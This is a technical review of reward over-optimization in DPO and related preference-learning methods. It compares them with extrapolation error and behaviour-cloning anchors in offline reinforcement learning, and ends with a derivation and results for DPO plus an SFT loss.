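Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold scores, but they found no clear scaling law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the best possible gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Raising $K$ above about $\log M$ therefore adds nothing to the best possible gain and risks over-optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles $\log M$, so 500 times as much data supports about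 twice the KL budget.

The experiments tested how the peak gain depends on $M$ over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they do not show whether the same relationship holds for a policy during training.

### The same curve in direct methods

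Because DPO has no separate reward model, it was not obvious that it would over-optimize in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three losses depend on the gap $x$ between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards:

| Method | Loss on one pair | Effect of a growing gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(x)$ | Always lowers the loss |
| IPO | $(x-1)^2$ | Raises the loss once the gap exceeds 1 |
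| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-x)$ | Makes no difference once the gap exceeds 1 |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. Every model had supervised fine-tuning first, then one pass through the preference data. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

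For all three losses, loosening the constraint raised the win rate up to a point. Beyond that, summaries got worse as the KL from the reference grew. This also happened within single runs. With a small $\beta$, most runs were best after about 25% of the data and got worse over the remaining 75%, while the KL kept growing. The decline therefore does not depend on seeing the same examples repeatedly.

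Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well when win rate replaced the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rate rises and then falls as $d$ grows than that the formula should include a logarithm.

The 1B model moved furthest from the reference and started to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization. In a direct method the policy is also the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reduced over-optimization. This may explain why the effect of size here seems to conflict with their other finding, that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The smaller Pythia models also relied more on length, a crude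 feature that explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's training changed the curve but did not remove the hump.

### Evidence from larger models

Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger models, but others have since found similar declines. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated the summarization task with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model as judge. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of the modified versions tested peaked after 30–40% of the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general instructions. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first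 few epochs and then dropped sharply, so the peak came much later than in the Reddit experiments.

The problem also occurs in larger models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes tuning the learning rate and the number of preference pairs for its 7B and 32B models because performance peaked at a point that depended on the task and then declined. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70B Llama model trained with $\beta = 0.05$ ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself in one setting only, and the researchers had to raise $\beta$ to 0.2. Scale therefore does not remove the problem, but neither paper traces the full performance curve across model sizes, so these cases cannot confirm that larger models are less prone to it.

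Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, compared many combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4B model, DPO gained 176 Elo points over the fine-tuned model, but the worst combinations left it below where it started. On their main dataset, the best overall combination at every size used a $\beta$ of 0.01, the lowest value tested, so a small $\beta$ was not enough by itself to make a model worse. The best combination for that dataset was the worst of the nine candidates on another dataset for both the 8B and the 14B model. They trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

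### Preference accuracy and output quality

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, developers could not have found the peak by tracking how well the model predicted preferences. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward, had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no more useful for finding the peak.

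Validation loss, measured on pairs held out from training, has the same weakness. Mahadik and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between low validation loss and performance on chat benchmarks, and 0.10 for tests with fixed answers. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest validation loss performed worst on chat. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss gave a suboptimal checkpoint.

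A model can keep ranking new pairs correctly while its own writing gets worse, because ranking tests it on responses that somebody else wrote. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new examples of the task it was trained on.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

A little linear algebra shows how much freedom the loss leaves for responses outside the data. List every possible response to a prompt, and let $v$ be the vector whose entries are $\log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Represent each comparison by a vector $q_i$ with 1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. The total loss is then

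$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i\cdot v\big),$$

where $g$ is the loss function of DPO, IPO or SLiC. Any vector $u$ with $q_i\cdot u = 0$ for every comparison can be added to $v$ without changing the loss. These vectors form the null space of the data.

The null space is enormous because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses, and 92,000 comparisons can fix at most 92,000 directions among them. The only other restriction is that the probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the recorded responses lose can go to responses outside the data.

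Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory labels, one saying that the first beats the second and the other the reverse. The vectors are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. Suppose the reference gives the first two responses equal probability. The DPO loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-x}) + \log(1+e^{x}),$$

which has its minimum of 1.39 at $x = 0$, where the policy also gives those two responses equal probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieves this, and so does (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). So, in the limit, does (0, 0, 1), which always gives the response that nobody judged.

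The contradiction is there to give the loss a finite minimum. The null space exists even without it, because lowering both log-probabilities of a single pair by the same amount leaves their gap unchanged.

Nothing in the loss prevents such a shift, but that doesn't mean training will cause one. If each response had its own logit, the two contradictory labels would cancel and gradient descent would leave the reference policy unchanged. In a real network, responses share parameters, so updates on recorded responses can also affect others.

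Rafailov and colleagues tested what a network does on a toy problem shaped like a tree. The policy makes three successive choices with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three of the sequences and then trained it on a single preference between two of those three. All three losses moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the preference data, and the probability of the recorded sequences could fall a long way. This happened with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs also distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions. One comparison is an extreme shortage of data, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

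The offline loss can allow these shifts because, as Nguyen and colleagues show, it approximates the KL penalty only near the reference policy. They expand the loss around $x = 0$. The first-order term rewards a larger gap, and the second-order term penalizes its square. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would match that of the reverse KL. With pairs from the reference, the match gets worse as the policy moves away, so the squared term becomes a less reliable restraint. In an example with four actions, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was large, but could point in opposing directions when it was small.

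### IPO's bounded margin

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023 partly because they thought DPO regularized too weakly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes their argument, which concerns preferences that are certain or nearly so. When one response always beats another, as in any pair labelled only once, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy then never gives the losing response, however large the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is.

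IPO replaces the reward in the objective with the probability of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the optimal policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. On a recorded pair, the loss becomes

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

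Rafailov and colleagues' version is the same apart from a rescaling of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target for $h$ is 5, which makes the odds in the winner's favour about 148 times what they were under the reference. If $h$ exceeds the target, training pushes it back down. With $\beta = 0.01$ the target is 50 and the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, so $h$ is still bounded, but too loosely to restrain it much.

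*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's fixed target is the same for a pair of nearly equal answers as for a pair with an obvious winner, so IPO pushes too hard on the first and too little on the second. The target can also be too small to change the ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference favours the loser by more than the target, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the loser.

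The experiments partly support Azar and colleagues. In Rafailov and colleagues' comparison, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO or SLiC at the same $\beta$ and over-optimized less, and the 6.9B model showed little or no decline. Some of the difference in KL may arise because $\beta$ sets a fixed target in IPO but not in DPO.

But IPO limits only the ratio between two recorded responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the probability of each response can still drift far from the reference, so the optimal policy is usually not unique. The null-space argument leads to the same conclusion because it holds for any function $g$, and IPO also moved probability to sequences outside the data in the tree experiment. A smaller target probably helps because the network has to change less to reach it, which changes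 the probabilities of other responses less.

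## What offline reinforcement learning learned about staying near the data

The source of the errors determines how much of offline reinforcement learning's experience with anchors applies to DPO. In tasks with many steps, an error in the estimated value of an unrecorded action can also spread to the estimated values of recorded actions.

### How an unrecorded action distorts a value estimate

In a task with many steps, a learner usually estimates a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each record in the dataset contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state, written $(s, a, r, s')$. It doesn't contain the total future reward, so the learner trains $Q(s,a)$ towards a target that uses its own estimate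 for the next step:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. On a fixed dataset it can go wrong as follows.

1. The learner draws a record $(s, a, r, s')$ and asks the current policy which action it would take in $s'$.
2. The policy differs from the behaviour policy that collected the data, so it may choose an action that nobody ever took in $s'$.
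3. The value network still outputs a number for this action, extrapolated from other actions, and the number may be badly wrong.
4. The error enters the target, so training also distorts the value of the recorded action $a$.
5. The policy moves towards the actions with the highest estimated values, which favours overestimates, and the next round of targets uses the new policy.

Suppose the dataset records two actions in state A. "Stay" earns 2 and ends the task, while "leave" earns nothing and leads to state B. The only recorded action in B, "stop", earns 1. The network assigns a value of 5 to "jump", an unrecorded action in B that actually earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for "leave" becomes 4.5 when it should be 0.9. The learner therefore leaves A, jumps in B, and earns 0 instead of 2.

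This happens even when the errors average zero. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Bootstrapping then accumulates the bias. In a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, overestimating the best next action by 0.1 at every step can add up to an error of about 10.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They point out that a learner with access to the environment would try the overrated action, see the poor result and correct its estimate, which an offline learner cannot do.

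### Worse than the policy that collected the data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG trains a value network (the critic) and a policy network (the actor), which learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. They trained it on three datasets, without any interaction with the environment.

| Dataset | How the researchers collected it |
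|---|---|
| Final buffer | They trained one DDPG agent for a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions, and kept everything it experienced |
| Concurrent | They trained two agents at the same time on the same records, but only one of them acted in the environment |
| Imitation | They recorded a million steps from a fully trained agent |

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the concurrent case, both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the offline agent did worse in every trial. Only the agent that acted could test its own overestimates. In the imitation case, the offline agent saw only expert behaviour but soon learned to take other actions, whose values it had overestimated.

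Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits which actions the learner may consider. A generative model trained on the dataset proposes several actions that are likely in the current state. A second network adjusts each one within a small range, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value. With a single proposal and no adjustment, this is close to behaviour cloning, while with unlimited proposals and adjustments it becomes ordinary Q-learning, which picks the highest-valued of all possible actions. In the example above, BCQ would probably never consider "jump", so the value of "leave" would stay near 0.9.

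BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One dataset contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did well on it, while cloning and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly. Plain cloning beat BCQ only when the data came from an expert without this added randomness.

A later version of BCQ chooses from a finite list of actions, which is closer to how a language model chooses tokens. It excludes any action whose probability under a cloned policy is less than 0.3 times that of the most likely action. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) tested it on nine Atari games, using ten million steps from one partly trained agent. It beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the agent that had collected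 the data, run without its exploratory noise. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to real improvement. A learner this close to its data could score well even with wrong rewards, so a good score alone is weak evidence that it has learned from the rewards.

The Atari comparison included KL-Control, which penalizes KL divergence from a cloned policy. KL-Control often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged, although more tuning might have prevented this. Standard algorithms can succeed offline when the data are varied enough. Agarwal and colleagues had found this earlier in 2019 using an Atari agent's full training history, 50 million steps collected as its policy changed.

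### Policy constraints and pessimistic values

BCQ restricts the available actions, while other policy constraints penalize the policy for moving away from the data. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many of these methods into one framework, BRAC, in which the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D\big(\pi, \pi_b\big).$$

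Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $D$ measures the distance between two policies, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $D$ is the reverse KL, this is the RLHF objective with a value function in place of the reward and the behaviour policy in place of the reference.

One study compared KL divergence with two other distances for penalizing a learned policy's departure from the behaviour policy. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares samples from the two policies using a measure of similarity between actions. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other. The tests covered four simulated robots with five datasets each, all collected by partly trained policies with varying amounts of noise. No distance was consistently better than the others, but policies trained with any of them outperformed the behaviour policy. Without a penalty,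 the underlying algorithm worked for only one robot.

The comparison also bears on a theoretical argument for MMD. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses a good action 10% of the time. A penalty that compares whole distributions discourages the learner from always choosing that action, but a penalty on support, the set of actions the behaviour policy ever takes, does not. Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from matching support. They suspected that their datasets varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state, and thought the distinction might matter in contextual bandits. Preference optimization can be treated as a contextual bandit, so their result is weak evidence about which divergence DPO should use.

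Another family of methods changes the value estimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, is a form of pessimism that trains the critic to give lower values to actions outside the data and higher values to recorded ones. In the earlier example, this training is meant to push the estimate for "jump" below that for "stop", so that a learner choosing the highest value would pick the recorded action.

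*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) describes another option, "one-step" methods, which estimate only the value of the behaviour policy and then use those estimates to improve the policy. Their targets use next actions from the dataset, so unrecorded actions don't distort them, but the improved policy can still choose an action that the value network overrates.

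### TD3+BC and a one-line anchor

By 2021 many offline methods had become elaborate. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they could change in a standard algorithm, TD3, and still make it work offline. They added a behaviour cloning term to the policy's objective, so that the policy maximizes

$$\lambda\, Q\big(s, \pi(s)\big) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2,$$

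averaged over the recorded states and actions. The first term rewards actions that the critic rates highly, and the second penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action. To make the balance less dependent on the scale of the rewards, they divide a constant, 2.5, by the average size of the $Q$ values to get $\lambda$. Apart from rescaling the state features, this is the only change.

They tested the method, TD3+BC, on 15 simulated-robot datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

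| Method | Total over 15 datasets | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 595 | not reported |
| BRAC (penalty on the policy) | 284 | not reported |
| CQL | 764 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 975 | 2 h 12 min |
| TD3+BC | 979 | 39 min |

TD3+BC performed as well as Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method that needs a separate model of the data, and took less than a third of the time. Removing the cloning term from TD3+BC ruined its performance on most datasets. The comparison with CQL is less certain because the public CQL code scored lower than its developers had reported. BRAC's total score, taken from earlier publications, is less than half that of plain cloning, mostly because BRAC did worse on datasets containing expert behaviour. A penalty for leaving the data therefore doesn't ensure that a learner does at least as well as imitation.

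Fujimoto and Gu also noticed that policies trained offline were unreliable even when their average scores were good. Some episodes went much worse than others, and the final score depended on exactly when training stopped. All the offline methods they tested had this problem, including their own.

### What ReBRAC added

Two years later, *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) updated TD3+BC with techniques that had become common in newer algorithms. The updated version, ReBRAC, has deeper networks and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic. It also applies a squared penalty to both the actor and the critic's targets, with a separate strength for each. The table gives average scores on three groups of D4RL tasks.

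| Tasks | TD3+BC | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locomotion | 70.3 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Maze navigation | 28.7 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| Hand manipulation | 49.9 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

Tarasov and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The full method averaged 72.2 in these tests. Without the actor's penalty it averaged 11.4, and without layer normalization it averaged 38.0. Removing the critic's penalty barely lowered the average, to 71.5. The anchor on the policy was therefore essential, but much of the performance also depended on layer normalization, which makes the critic less prone to wild extrapolation.

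This test cannot show why the actor's anchor mattered so much. The actor chooses the robot's actions and also supplies the next actions used in the critic's targets. Without its penalty, the actor can exploit the critic's errors and feed more of them back into training. Only the first problem, exploiting errors, has a counterpart in DPO.

Recent work still builds on these methods. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) uses TD3+BC and ReBRAC as base algorithms, and needs layer normalization to stabilize the critic on several hard tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) lists the strength of the cloning term as one of the two settings that affect ReBRAC most. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) combined an anchored policy with a more flexible policy network and new critics. Their method averaged 74.8 over ten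 groups of OGBench tasks, against 52.3 for the next best method. Because they changed many components at once and tuned them extensively, the result shows that anchored methods remain competitive but not how much the anchor contributes.

### An anchor that moves

A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can improve. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) therefore tries dividing the improvement into stages. The first actor stays close to the recorded actions, as in TD3+BC. The second stays close to the first, the third to the second, and so on, and only the last actor controls the robot. A number $T$ sets the total movement allowed, so a larger $T$ means a weaker anchor overall. With four stages, each gets a quarter of $T$.

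They trained on nine D4RL locomotion datasets and averaged the scores over three ranges of $T$, which they chose after seeing the results.

| Range of $T$ | TD3+BC (one stage) | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

With a strong anchor, the number of stages made little difference. With a weaker one, TD3+BC deteriorated quickly while the four-stage version held up much better. To test whether the moving anchor explained this, Choi and colleagues ran a control in which all the later actors stayed close to the first actor instead of to their immediate predecessors. On average, the moving anchor did 0.73 points worse than this fixed one, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

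The critic's targets may explain part of the gain. Only the first actor supplies the next actions used in those targets, and it has a much stronger anchor than a one-stage policy with the same $T$. At $T = 4$, for example, its own share is 1, well within the range where TD3+BC works. In a separate comparison, the first actor stayed closer to the recorded actions than the TD3+BC policy did, while the last actor moved further away. This is consistent with much of the anchor's benefit coming from more reliable targets, though Choi and colleagues did not show that the critic was more accurate.

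### What DPO has in common with offline reinforcement learning

Like offline reinforcement learning, DPO trains on a fixed dataset, and the resulting policy may choose actions outside it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

The selection of errors doesn't depend on bootstrapping. Gao and colleagues found over-optimization even with best-of-n sampling, which has no bootstrapped targets. In DPO no separate step searches for high-scoring responses, because the implicit reward is itself a statement about probability. Rearranging its definition gives

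$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = e^{\,s_\theta(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward that is too high by 0.3 makes the response about 20 times as likely as it should be. A response becomes overrated and gains probability at the same time.

DPO and offline reinforcement learning differ most in their training targets: DPO uses recorded labels, while offline reinforcement learning uses estimated future values. If DPO gives an unrecorded response too high a reward, the labels stay the same, so the error cannot build up through a chain of targets. It can still spread through shared network parameters, as happens in likelihood displacement. Dividing a response into steps doesn't introduce bootstrapping either. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) applies DPO to individual steps of a search task by pairing actions from a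 more successful and a less successful episode, without needing a value function.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt provide some evidence on what bootstrapping contributes. Their method compares two actions, as DPO does, so that the incomputable sum cancels, but it keeps a separate critic. On six locomotion datasets, it averaged 82.7 with ordinary bootstrapped values and 80.0 with one-step values, which avoid unrecorded next actions. On four maze datasets, the averages were 78.0 and 29.0. A learner does better in the mazes if it combines parts of different recorded routes, which requires estimating what a new policy would achieve later. When a whole response is one action, there are no routes to combine, so DPO loses little by not using bootstrapped values.

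### One object for reward and policy

An offline learner with a separate critic can constrain its policy even when the critic is wrong. Its developers can also keep the critic and train a new, more cautious policy from it. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same object, so an error in one is an error in the other. Two of the remedies also become the same, because lowering the implicit reward of an unrecorded response, as CQL would lower its value, makes that response less likely relative to the reference, which is what a policy constraint does.

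Having a single object also limits how the errors can look. A critic's values can grow without bound, and in the Hopper experiments they sometimes diverged. DPO's implicit rewards have to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,s_\theta(y)/\beta}\big] = 1,$$

because the policy's probabilities sum to one (assuming the reference gives every response some probability). DPO therefore cannot overrate every response at once. If some become more likely than they were under the reference, others must become less likely. No response's implicit reward can exceed $\beta\log\big(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is about 6.9 for a response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. This rules out runaway values, but the policy can still put nearly all its probability on a bad response.

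### Which lessons transfer

The argument for restraining a policy where its reward estimates are unreliable also applies to preference optimization, because it depends only on the data being fixed and on the fact that optimization selects for errors in those estimates. Internal measures of progress can also mislead in both settings. Wu and colleagues found that the average learned $Q$ value was a poor guide to how well a policy performed, even when the values looked reasonable. DPO's training loss and preference accuracy have the same weakness. Developers of language models have an easier remedy, because they can sample responses from a finished model and have someone judge them, whereas testing a policy on a real robot or patient may be dangerous.

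The failures of unanchored offline learners cannot show how much a stronger anchor would help DPO. ReBRAC's score drops from 72.2 to 11.4 without its anchor, but part of that drop comes from damage to the critic's targets, and DPO has no critic.

The form of the anchor needs care too. A TD3+BC policy outputs one action per state, so pulling that action towards the recorded one controls everything the policy does there. A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of responses. Doubling the probability of a recorded response from 0.001 to 0.002 still leaves 99.8% of the probability on other responses, and the effect on those depends on how the network generalizes. Distance is also less informative for text, because adding "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning, while two similar movements of a robot's joint usually have similar results.

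An anchor, by contrast, can restrain a policy without bootstrapping. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this in a one-step task where the learner knows the true value of every action. The best action is $(0,0)$, but the recorded actions centre on $(2,2)$. With the squared penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise is $(1,1)$, halfway between them. The experiments confirmed that the cloning term kept the policy away from the best action, even though the values had no errors for it to guard against.

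## The case that an imitation term supplies the missing caution

The cloning term in TD3+BC was a practical fix, but Liu and colleagues give its counterpart in preference optimization a theoretical basis. They start from a pessimistic rule for choosing a policy and show that it reduces to the DPO loss plus an SFT loss. If the argument holds, the SFT loss supplies the missing caution with almost no extra computation, because computing the DPO loss already produces the log-probability it needs.

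### Judging a policy by an unfavourable reward

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well while disagreeing about responses that nobody compared. Liu and colleagues judge each policy by a reward that makes it look bad, but they charge that reward for fitting the data poorly. If $L(r)$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward $r$ on the dataset, they look for the policy that solves

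$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{L(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\},$$

averaged over prompts. The number $\eta$ sets how much the low estimate counts against the fit. The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is there because comparisons reveal only gaps between rewards, so a policy's value has to be measured against something.

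In their toy case, the only label ranks a above b. A reward that puts c far below a fits this label as well as one that puts c on top, so a policy that often answers c has a very low worst-case score. If the baseline always answers a, a policy that does the same matches it under every reward $r$. Imitating the baseline is therefore the safe choice where the data don't determine the reward.

### From that rule to DPO plus SFT

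As written, the rule requires a search over rewards for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues remove this search in four steps.

1. Swap the order, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. Under conditions on the class of rewards, the same policy solves both versions.
2. Solve for the policy. With $r$ fixed, the terms that involve $\pi$ are the RLHF objective, whose solution $\pi_r$ is already known. The objective's best value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, so the remaining problem is to minimize

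$$L(r) + \eta\Big(\beta\log Z_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

3. Write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as in the derivation of DPO: $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes the DPO loss, and the two $\beta\log Z_r$ terms in the bracket cancel.
4. Drop $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which training cannot change. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$, this leaves

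$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline, which gives DPO+SFT.

The caution comes from the bracket in step 2, which measures how much the best policy for a reward would gain over the baseline, net of the KL penalty. Minimizing it favours rewards under which the best policy improves little on the chosen responses, unless the comparisons support a larger improvement.

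### The toy case with the added term

In the toy case, the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Both (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) minimize the DPO loss, although the second gives half the probability to the worst response. Adding the SFT loss with any positive weight makes (1, 0, 0) the only minimum, and it is also the best policy under the true rewards.

The example works partly because the label is right. With true rewards of 1 and 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model gives b a 38% chance of winning the comparison. If b had won, the same loss would have put all the probability on b. That would still be better than c, but worse than the reference policy, whose average reward is 0.675. The added term keeps the policy from shifting to unseen responses by making it imitate whichever response was chosen, even if the label is wrong.

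### Why a larger β is no substitute

Liu and colleagues argue that $\beta$ cannot do the SFT term's job, because it changes only the size of a DPO step on a given pair. With $x$ for the gap between the two implicit rewards and $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities, that step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-x)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big).$$

If a step in this direction lowers the winner's probability, a smaller one lowers it by less. With the SFT term the step becomes

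$$\beta\big(\sigma(-x) + \eta\big)\,g_w - \beta\,\sigma(-x)\,g_l,$$

which gives the winner's gradient more weight than the loser's and so turns the vector.

The claim holds exactly for a single pair. Over a batch, $\beta$ also affects how much each pair counts relative to the others, which can change the direction of the total gradient. But that gradient is still a combination of differences between winners and losers, so it never acts on a winner's probability alone.

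The amount of turning depends on $\eta$, because the winner's weight is $1 + \eta/\sigma(-x)$ times the loser's. With $\eta = 0.005$, the value Liu and colleagues chose, this ratio is 1.01 at the start of training, when $\sigma(-x)$ is 0.5, and reaches 1.2 once the model predicts the label with 97.5% confidence. In the pair considered earlier, the loser's gradient was 1.5 times as long as the winner's, and the cosine between them was 0.8. A ratio of 1.2 was the lowest that kept the winner's probability from falling. At this setting, the SFT term hardly affects a pair until the model ranks it confidently, and then it increasingly counteracts DPO's continuing push.

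### The guarantee and its conditions

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their policy's true expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference comparisons in the data. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The bound is larger if the comparison policy is far from the reference in KL, if the class of rewards is complex, or if the data cover the comparison policy poorly. It does not depend on how well the data cover other policies, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

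The proof needs several conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the class of rewards contains the true one, with values between 0 and some maximum $R$.
- The recorded pairs cover comparisons between the comparison policy and the baseline. Choosing the preferred responses as the baseline helps, because the dataset contains them.
- The class of rewards is compact and close enough to convex for the swap in step 1. Linear rewards can meet this condition, but nothing ensures that the rewards a neural network can represent do.
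- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The constants in the bound are also large. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 14 for $R = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The bound shows that the error shrinks at a good rate, but not that it is small for a dataset of realistic size. DPO plus SFT can provably fail when the conditions do not hold.

The bound also extends to prompts from a new distribution. If no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training, the bound grows by at most a factor of $C$. Liu and colleagues checked this condition for two benchmarks by reducing 1,536-dimensional prompt embeddings to two dimensions and looking for overlap. This is weak support because prompts can differ in the dimensions that the projection discards.

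### Results on the Zephyr models

Zephyr is a series of open chat models trained with DPO. Liu and colleagues repeated two of its training recipes with and without the SFT term, keeping the other settings the same. One started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The other started from a fine-tuned Gemma-7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, which measure how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own.

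| Model | Benchmark | Reference | DPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
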